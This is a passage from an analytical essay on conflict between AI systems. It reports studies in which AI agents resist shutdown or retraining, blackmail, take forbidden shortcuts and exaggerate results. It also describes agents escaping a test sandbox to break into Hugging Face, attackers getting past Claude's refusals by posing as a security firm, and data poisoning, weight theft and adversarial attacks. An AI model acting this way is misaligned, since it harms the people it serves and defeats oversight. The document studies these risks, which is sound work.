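The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A civilian AI whose developers trust it also has the advantage of cooperation, and Turchin and Denkenberger themselves suggest that a company such as Google could be the best place for such a project. Armed forces may acquire the project by taking over the company's work, as happened with the Manhattan Project. Otherwise, a military project also has to win the cooperation of engineers, and the Pentagon's experience with Anthropic suggests that it cannot take this for granted.

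### How close the contenders would be

The number of rival AIs depends partly on how long the first one has to itself. Turchin and Denkenberger call their eight-hour gap between the first and second of 1,000 teams a median, but it is nearer to the mean. If T is the length of the period and n is the number of teams, the chance that the gap is longer than x is:

(1 − x/T)ⁿ

A year has 8,760 hours, so the mean gap, T/(n + 1), is about 8.8 hours. The median is the value of x that makes the chance one half, which is about 6 hours. The mean is higher because a few long gaps pull it up.

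The number of serious contenders affects the gap much more than this correction does. With ten teams instead of 1,000, the mean gap is about 33 days and the median about 24. Since most real teams were working on narrow systems, the smaller number of teams may be the better guide.

The successes of real projects also bunch together more than random draws would, because teams read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed rival patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. A team that learns it is about to lose may also launch an AI that is not ready. But a project with far more computing power than the rest could be months ahead of all of them.

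After the start, the outcome depends on whether the gap between the leader and the followers grows. Bostrom expects the leader to pull away as each improvement makes the next one easier. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may slow over time, which would let the followers catch up. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, call Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* perhaps one of the strongest arguments against rapid self-improvement.

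If Thorstad is right, sudden conquest is less likely and AIs have less urgent reason to arm, because no rival could become unbeatable within days. People would also have time to notice an AI that was arming and stop it. But slower progress leaves more AIs of similar strength in existence at once, which Turchin and Denkenberger think would push them into building destructive weapons.

### How two benevolent AIs could come to blows

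Two AIs built to serve people in general can still obstruct each other. Suppose one exists to save as many lives as possible and the other to protect people's freedom. During an epidemic, the life-saving AI tries to get the location records of every phone to trace infections. The other blocks access because a government with such records may go on using them afterwards.

The life-saving AI could promise to delete the records later, but the other AI would have to trust it, since an AI can fake even its source code. People could inspect both systems and vouch for them, but Thorstad, who doubts much of the case for alarm, accepts that even current systems are hard to interpret.

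A small amount of doubt about each other may be enough to start two AIs arming. Suppose that arming would keep an AI safe but reduce the good it could do by 5%, and that a hostile rival would destroy everything an unarmed AI does. The AI would then expect to do more good by arming whenever the chance that its rival is lying about its intentions exceeds 5%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the effect on the rival, which has its own threshold and may become more suspicious when it sees the other AI arm.

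Turchin and Denkenberger think that if even one AI holds back from full cooperation, all of them would have to arm, perhaps under a truce. An AI might build weapons just to improve its bargaining position, with no plan to use them. They also suggest that two rival AIs could build doomsday weapons with incompatible triggers, so that whatever happens sets one off. Or, since both value human life, each could threaten to torture people unless the other shut down.

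An AI that had learned never to harm innocent people would not make the hostage threat. The danger is greater with an AI that adds up total good and accepts any means of increasing it. But if that AI values human life, it would lose by carrying out the threat, so its rival has a reason to doubt that it would.

An AI may also gain from limiting its own freedom. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the usual convergent goals have exceptions when other agents respond to what an AI wants. An AI might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be willing to deal with it. This would help the two AIs in the epidemic only if the change were visible from outside, so improving methods of inspection could do more to keep peace between them than improving their intentions.

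### When the means become the end

Turchin and Denkenberger also worry that arming could change an AI's goals, which they call value drift. An AI that has built good weapons has an easy, tested way of solving problems, and it may use force where negotiation would have worked. They compare this to arms manufacturers and military officials who lobby for more military action. The AI might also never conclude that it is safe enough to stop arming. Once it had dealt with every rival on Earth, it could prepare for conflict with its own distant copies or with aliens, and put off helping people.

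This is in tension with the argument for arming in the first place. Omohundro's list of things that most AIs would seek includes keeping their goals unchanged, so an AI that follows the list should resist drift. Turchin and Denkenberger can reply that the AI might keep its goal but never get around to pursuing it, much as a government can sincerely promise to build hospitals and still spend the money on its army every year.

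They argue that when there are several rivals, foreseeing this would not be enough for even a very intelligent AI to limit its military spending. Scientists from the Manhattan Project warned in 1945 that a nuclear arms race could produce enough weapons to destroy humanity, but the race went ahead. The argument is reasonable for AIs that face armed opponents, but it does not explain why an AI that had beaten all its rivals would keep arming, except through fear of enemies that may not exist, such as aliens. A good planner should be able to decide how much to spend on defending against that possibility.

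The historical evidence for this drift toward arms is weak. Turchin and Denkenberger point to Christianity, a religion of love whose empires went to war, and to the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives and spent enormous sums on weapons. They chose these cases because the outcomes were bad. The campaign to eradicate smallpox also had a global goal, and it succeeded during the Cold War with help from both the United States and the Soviet Union. It did not have to defeat any state, though vaccinators sometimes used force on people who refused, which shows that wide goals can lead to coercion.

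Soviet leaders also had their own power to protect, so their choices are weak evidence of how an AI that really does put people's welfare first would act. The comparison is more useful as a warning about an AI that mostly lacks the good goals its maker describes.

### What current models do

Researchers have tested smaller versions of the tendencies in Omohundro's list, mostly by giving a model a task and seeing whether it breaks rules, resists shutdown or holds on to resources. No published experiment has tested them in a benevolent AI that has to look after a planet and defeat a rival.

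Early results were hard to interpret. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in a fictional company. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward the behaviour but has serious weaknesses. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. The rating does not estimate how likely the danger is.

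In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make the setting more ordinary. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as fixing a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. They varied the conditions in eight ways and ran every combination three times.

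The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In one such case, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget and noted that the finance department would reconcile it afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

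This gives some support to the premise that obstacles push an AI toward forbidden means. But even when the official route was blocked, the models avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of runs. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a more important goal leads an AI to use harsher methods. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the rules cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, so human direction helped but did not solve the problem.

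Zhang and colleagues found more resistance when the decision concerned the AI itself. They tested 15 models in 142 simulated situations in which a person asked an AI agent, for example, to shut down, accept retraining or hand its work to a replacement. The agents resisted to some degree in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This count includes mild protest, but in 70% of the runs with resistance, what the person needed never happened. Requests to give up access or computing power triggered resistance most often, at 69%, and requests to shut down ranked near the middle. The 69% figure is the result closest to the idea that AIs hold on to resources.

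The resistance seldom looked like preparation for war. In more than a third of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay, but a manager might consider it polite. Another AI played the person and said nothing after handing over the decision, so the agents met none of the pushback a real owner might give.

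Zhang and colleagues found that a coding agent resisted in 10% of runs when a person asked it to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. This matters for benevolent AI because concern for others, or at least behaviour that resembles it, made the agent much more likely to resist removal. When the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited the task as their reason fell from 12% to 6%.

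## How much advantage a larger AI has

A coding agent that holds the only copy of a clinic's notes can delay one person who wants to remove it. A ministry with a larger AI is a harder opponent, but how much harder depends on whether the larger AI was trained with more computing power, has more computing power to run on, has more copies, or has better access to data and machines.

### What "larger" can mean

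Developers use training compute once, when they make the model, and every copy benefits from it. More of it usually produces a more capable model, though the method also matters. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, beat two earlier superhuman programs after the equivalent of one graphics chip working for 513 days. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, credit its design with making training several orders of magnitude more efficient than before. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the company DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero, the system he built on, as plain as possible, so many easy improvements remained. A ministry could therefore spend ten times as much as a rival on training and still end up with the worse model.

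Running compute is the computing power a model uses while it works. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest promising moves, then plays them out, evaluates the resulting positions and revises its first guess. More computing power lets it examine more positions before each move. KataGo's training team estimates that each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 points on the Elo rating scale, which means winning about 70% to 81% of games against the same program at half the speed. A language model can use extra running compute to reason for longer or make more attempts. This helps most when the model can check the result, such as by running software to see whether it crashes. It cannot find out whether an enemy general has decided to surrender just by reasoning for longer.

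More copies let an AI do more things at once. A thousand copies can inspect a thousand hospital computers in the time one copy takes to inspect one, but they can't speed up a job whose steps must be done in order. Copies also tend to overlook the same things. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a network. If their chances were independent, 100 copies would find it 63% of the time and 300 copies 95% of the time, but if they all searched in exactly the same way, 300 copies would do no better than one.

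Access to data can matter more than any of this. During the Iran war, the US military combined Claude with Maven, a system built by Palantir, to sift classified data from satellites and other surveillance. Together they suggested hundreds of targets and gave their locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The same model could not have done this without the surveillance data. Hegseth has called "data hoarding" inside the military a national security risk, Air University reports. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the main change in American military AI is the combination of leading models, cloud computing and operational data on classified networks. Defenders also have useful data, such as a hospital network's records of its own normal activity, which an attacker would have to obtain.

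A military AI may also control machines such as drones and missiles, which let it keep fighting after it has lost in cyberspace. A civilian AI without such machines depends on people to respond.

### What a rating lead is worth

Chess players use Elo ratings to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. If one side leads by D points, its expected score is:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Where there are no draws, a side with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time, and a side with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. How much a 400-point lead helps depends on what the stronger side has to achieve. If the results are independent, a ministry with that lead succeeds only 39% of the time when it must break into all ten of ten separately defended networks, but almost never fails when any one of them will do.

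The formula also assumes that one number can describe a player's strength, so if A beats B 91% of the time and B beats C 91% of the time, A should beat C 99% of the time. This fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Real contests can also be partly circular in this way.

Strength also varies with the task. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network that a volunteer spent months adapting to boards larger than the standard 19 by 19. It should be many hundreds of Elo points stronger than the official networks on boards with sides in the high 20s, and it nearly always wins on boards in the 30s, where the official networks start playing nonsense. Another network, adapted only to 9-by-9 boards, has lost the ability to evaluate positions on other sizes. A modest AI trained on hospital computer networks might likewise outperform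 a larger general one on those networks and be useless anywhere else.

Elo ratings are calculated from many games played under fixed rules. Two AIs that have never fought, and may fight only one war, have no record from which anyone could calculate a 400-point lead.

### What numbers are worth

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a model of numbers in battle during the First World War. Suppose that two forces, A and B, can all shoot at each other, and that each unit destroys enemies at a steady rate, a for A's units and b for B's. Each side then shrinks in proportion to the number of enemies still firing:

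dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so a force's strength is its quality times the square of its number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force of 300 units that fights 100 of equal quality destroys them and has about 283 units left. Each of the 100 would have to be nine times as effective to force a draw. If the law applied to AIs, many cheap copies would be very hard to beat with a few far more capable ones.

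Lanchester's square law fits drones that shoot at one another over open water fairly well, but it fits software much less well. When only a few units can fight at a time, as in a narrow pass, his linear law applies instead, and a force three times as large can be matched by one whose units are three times as good. Copies of an AI that all have to get through one guarded entry point face a similar limit. Software also doesn't suffer casualties as an army does. A defender can restart a stopped copy from a backup within minutes, while a power cut at one data centre can stop thousands of copies at once. And since identical copies share their weaknesses, a trick that defeats one may defeat all of them.

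### Weak programs that beat strong ones

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found tricks that beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, by training other programs solely to defeat it. Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one won 97% of its games against a version that did look ahead and was much stronger than the best human players.

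Even amateurs could beat the second attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Under the Elo formula, a 97% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points. But KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

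KataGo did better with more computation per move, but it still lost 72% of its games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. A member of the team who plays Go well learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless for him.

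The result depended on the attacker being able to practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and to find out how that copy would respond to any position. A ministry that buys a civilian AI can practise against it in a similar way, but the AI's developer can't practise against a system on the ministry's classified network. The larger side could therefore gain more from such tricks than the smaller one. Secrecy gives some protection, since the attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had not practised against. But people have used the ring trick by hand against both.

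### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and by May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers to test this defence and two others.

A new version of the ring attack won 56% of its games against KataGo's latest network, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games against a slightly older network that examined 512 positions per move.

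For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to fix it. The last attacker still won 42% of its games when the defender examined 65,000 positions, although it was trained with only 26% as much computing power as the defender. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Using more computing power during play was a good defence against that attacker, so size can still be a large advantage.

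The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can process the whole board at once. It lost 78% of its games to a new ring attacker.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that the balance favoured the attacker. Defenders did learn to beat almost any attack they had already met, and over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. That ratio looks excellent for the defence by Jervis's measure, which is how much it costs to offset each dollar spent on attack. But a defender can only train against an attack once someone has found it, and in a war the first successful attack may be enough.

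Later work has made the ring attack less effective. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with the older kind and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, they tested this on a fixed set of 24 games supplied by Wang's team, which is an easier test than a new attacker trained to find any remaining weakness. KataGo's main project switched to transformers in August 2026. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make such networks truly reliable on them.

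Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier places to defend, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the defender plays far better than any human. In war, unlike in Go, the larger side can draw on extra forces and keep going after many losses. Studies of language models generally find that attackers succeed more often the more capable they are relative to their targets. A military with a more capable AI should therefore expect an advantage, though the Go results are a good reason not to treat it as guaranteed.

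### Who has the largest systems

Companies rather than armed forces train the most capable AI models and own most of the computing power used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. AI computing power is usually measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million.

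The Pentagon is trying to build more computing power of its own. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in the 2027 fiscal year. Budget documents describe a move from scattered clusters of chips to secure data centres at several sites, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of a large Chinese site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the whole request would buy about 370,000, well short of what either OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2025, though the money would probably buy more computing power if spent on Nvidia's more efficient chips. The Pentagon would also have to keep buying to maintain its share. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity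 is doubling every 7 months*), and at that rate an owner that stopped buying would see its share halve in seven months.

For now, a military gets a larger AI mainly by buying access to one. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies supply it for "lawful operational use", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, 2026). If one supplier refused, the Pentagon would still have access to several very large systems.

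A government can also commandeer an AI, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. This could quickly give the government the chips and the weights, but not the engineers' goodwill. A country without a leading AI company could seek access from an ally, but the ally could withdraw it when the country needs it most.

The developer of a civilian AI may be in a similar position, because companies that use AI chips often rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts users separately from owners for this reason. It lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a huge data centre that belongs to SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, is one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers. If Anthropic and the Pentagon came into conflict, SpaceX would have to choose between them.

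Total size is also a poor guide to how much computing power each side brings to a particular fight. A company with a million chips needs most of them for its customers and research, and might spare 1,000 to guard hospitals. A ministry with 50,000 chips could use 20,000 to attack the same hospitals. It would then have twenty times as many chips in that fight as the company, despite having one-twentieth as many overall.

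### The gap between the United States and China

Countries differ greatly in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger.

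Horinger is about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, but the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the largest data centre keeps growing at the same pace, it will by then be about 35 times as large as Horinger, compared with 14 times now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

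China's best open-weight model is only months behind the best public models, so the gap in ability is far smaller than the gap in chips. The chip shortage may have more effect on how many copies China can run than on how capable each copy is. If each copy needed eight H100-equivalents (an invented figure), Colossus 2 could run about 140,000 copies and Horinger about 10,000. In a battle that followed Lanchester's square law, each of Horinger's copies would have to be almost 200 times as effective as each of Colossus 2's for the two sides to be equal. But 10,000 copies might be plenty to find one flaw that nobody else had noticed.

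## The ways one AI can act against another

In the opening example, the ministry wants to overcome the AI that guards the hospitals and power stations. It could break into the AI's computers, feed it false information, steal or change its weights, attack its building and power supply, or use up its computing power. AI has already done most of the work in real computer break-ins. Evidence about the other methods comes mainly from experiments, accidents and wartime attacks by people.

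### Breaking into its computers

An AI is software, so whoever controls the computers it runs on can stop it, read its work or change its instructions. Even a mediocre hacker with an administrator's password can switch off an AI that is far better at strategy. But control of one machine may not give access to the next, and the operators can restart a stopped copy somewhere else. An intruder who wants more than a brief interruption has to spread to many machines or stay hidden.

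In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. An attacker with this fault might believe it had disabled the hospitals' AI when it had not.

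The other well-documented case began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Some safeguards were switched off so that the test would show the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting out on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems without having been told to. They copied four private collections of code and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines.

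OpenAI had several warnings. Since May, agents had been using a shared software store to leave one another notes, such as requests for missing files. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

By then, Hugging Face had found the intruder but did not know whose models were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and its staff then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese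 open-weight model, on its own machines.

The Hugging Face breach came fairly close to a contest between AIs, though people directed the defence and the attacking agents were only trying to pass a test. The attacking agents had their safeguards turned down, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reported, while the models the defenders tried first had theirs on. A civilian AI with strict safeguards could be at the same disadvantage in a war if it refused to examine malicious software used against it.

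### False and poisoned inputs

An attacker who can't get into an AI's computers may still be able to control its inputs. Programs did this to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI, using only legal moves. An army could try something similar with dummy missile launchers, fake radio traffic or planted documents. If the deception works, the AI keeps running and its owners keep trusting it, which can do more damage than a shutdown. For example, if an AI protecting hospitals mistakes a ministry's hackers for a maintenance crew, the hospitals are worse off than with no AI, because the staff will think they are protected.

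Anthropic found that the hackers in the 2025 campaign deceived Claude by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude's training to refuse such work did not help because Claude misunderstood what it was being asked to do.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a few hundred planted documents could give language models of quite different sizes the same hidden behaviour. The larger models were no harder to poison, even though they had learned from far more clean data. But the hidden behaviour was only to produce gibberish, and all the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

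A military would find poisoning hard to use on demand. It would have to plant the poisoned data months or years before a war, without knowing whether the developer would filter it out or whether later training would remove its effect. Deceiving an AI that is already running is quicker, but the defender can check the AI's output against other evidence. For example, a dummy launcher may look real on camera but be too cold to pass for a real one on a heat sensor. No state has publicly said that it poisoned a rival's military AI.

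### Stealing or changing its weights

Someone who steals an AI's weights gets a system of the same ability without paying to train it, and can train away its refusals. The owner still has the original, so the theft doesn't disable the AI. The thief can also practise against the copy until they find a weakness, as the attackers in the Go experiments did. Practising this way may be more useful to the ministry than running the stolen model, since the ministry already has a larger one. If the developer has already supplied the weights for use on a classified network, the ministry doesn't need to steal them.

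Changing the weights is a more direct attack. An intruder could make the hospitals' AI ignore certain visitors or perform slightly worse at everything. The operators might not notice, because nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights. But comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal any change. Getting the desired effect without obvious side effects also takes skill and some training.

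In 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA models, someone leaked the weights online, where anyone could download them. The leak took one person with access and no help from an advanced AI. The weights of the largest current models are harder to move unnoticed because the files are so big.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had altered the models stored there, they could have affected many AIs at once, because people all over the world download and run those models. That would have been worse than theft, but Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with any public model.

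### Attacking the building and the power supply

Bombing a data centre stops every copy of an AI inside it, however capable the AI is. Cutting the power can do the same once the backup generators run out of fuel. But the attacker needs to know where the AI runs, and copies in other countries will keep working. The power line may also supply a hospital, though that doesn't always deter armies. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and grid since 2022.

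In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI. He defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend. In his scenario, the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

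One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks such an attack could make sense only if the AI threatened the survival of humanity or the US government and the attack hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If people know which data centres matter, he would rather cut the power to those data centres.

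Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies can't spread or coordinate. This would be difficult because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. An attack on the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would need fewer targets, and nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But it would hinder people more than the AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

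The ministry has a much easier problem, because it wants to defeat one AI in one city. It may be able to do that by cutting a few cables, though this would also disconnect the hospitals.

### Using up its computing power

An attacker can weaken an AI by taking up the computing power it runs on. Criminals already plant programs on other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which slows the machines as a side effect. A ministry could use the same method to slow an AI deliberately, or it could legally outbid the AI's developer for rented chips.

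Results from Go give a rough idea of how much losing computing power could weaken an AI. A copy of KataGo that loses half its computing power should win only 19% to 30% of games against one that keeps it all. The same loss may hardly affect an AI that only has to check passwords.

OpenAI reports that four days before the escape in July 2026, agents in its tests accidentally overloaded the shared software store, which stopped working. The failure set off an alarm, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken control of the store. Overloading a machine is therefore a poor method for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The defender can also limit outsiders' use of the machine or disconnect them.

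### What armed forces are building

Counter-AI is military action meant to make an opponent's AI fail, make mistakes or stop. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks American military AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Experts who do this kind of work also learn a good deal about how to attack other countries' AI.

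Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for RAND describes a Chinese military doctrine that treats war as a contest between systems of sensors, commanders and weapons. The aim is to paralyse the enemy's system by disrupting the flow of information and striking the parts that hold the system together. The doctrine predates today's AI models but applies well to them. An AI that turns satellite pictures into target lists, as Claude and Maven did in the Iran war, is useless if the pictures stop arriving, so an opponent may not need to attack the AI itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI for a 2024 study and found that they expressed doubts about the Chinese armed forces' own data, communications and ability to trust AI systems.

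The clearest public example of an AI weapon for use inside computer networks is ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme of US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and hacks military targets. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, reports on documents the command prepared for possible contractors. The documents describe AI agents that would move from device to device through a foreign network, including machines with no internet connection. An agent would find its target and "neutralize" it, which could mean temporarily disabling it or deleting something from it. The agent would then erase itself. The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to the documents.

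The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE software "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to a public event page cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). Slides from a meeting in June give the example of an agent that lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The Army received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October without naming the winner. The slides give a prototype date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which looks optimistic for a company that did not yet have a contract in October.

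ECHOTRIBBLE can have targets other than AIs, but software that can disable a program on an enemy's server could also disable an AI running there.

Four days after the Army made its choice, the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, gave a much more cautious account of its agents at a conference in Washington. "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", he said (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each team of agents reported to a team of people every day, and a board decided which tasks an agent could do alone. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the agents had started in a sandbox and then moved to the Army's own network. Eubank said that none of them "have strayed to this point". In August he had said that people still carried all the risk, according to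 DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

Both accounts can be true. Eubank was talking about the agents the command has now, which mostly seem to work on the Army's own network, while the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe something the command wants to buy. He also said that the command would loosen the agents' guardrails as they learned. The agents are attractive because they are fast. By his account, an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months.

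But daily reports would not work for ECHOTRIBBLE. An agent hiding in an enemy's network has to send out as little as possible, and on a machine with no connection it may be unable to send anything. People would have to set its limits before releasing it, and the documents mention "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, told Biddle he worries about the route the agent takes. If the enemy is using an American water utility's computers as a base, the agent might disable the utility on its way. His worry has some basis, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by a path nobody at OpenAI had intended. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

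People inside the Army share some of these concerns. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write that armed forces face a "control deficit" because the technology is advancing faster than the means of using it responsibly. The command has also sped up its plans. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap, developed from a 2023 order, that envisaged semi-autonomous agents by 2033. Three years after the order, the command was asking companies for agents that need hardly any supervision.

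The Army is also building defensive agents. Its Project Griffin is meant to take in data from sensors across the Army's networks and respond to attacks automatically. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the project from more than 100 submissions (Harper, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, 2026). An Army official warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (quoted in Lawrence, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, 2026). Agents that can shut off parts of a network to stop an intruder could do a lot of damage if the intruder gained control of them.

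### AI made to fight a rogue AI

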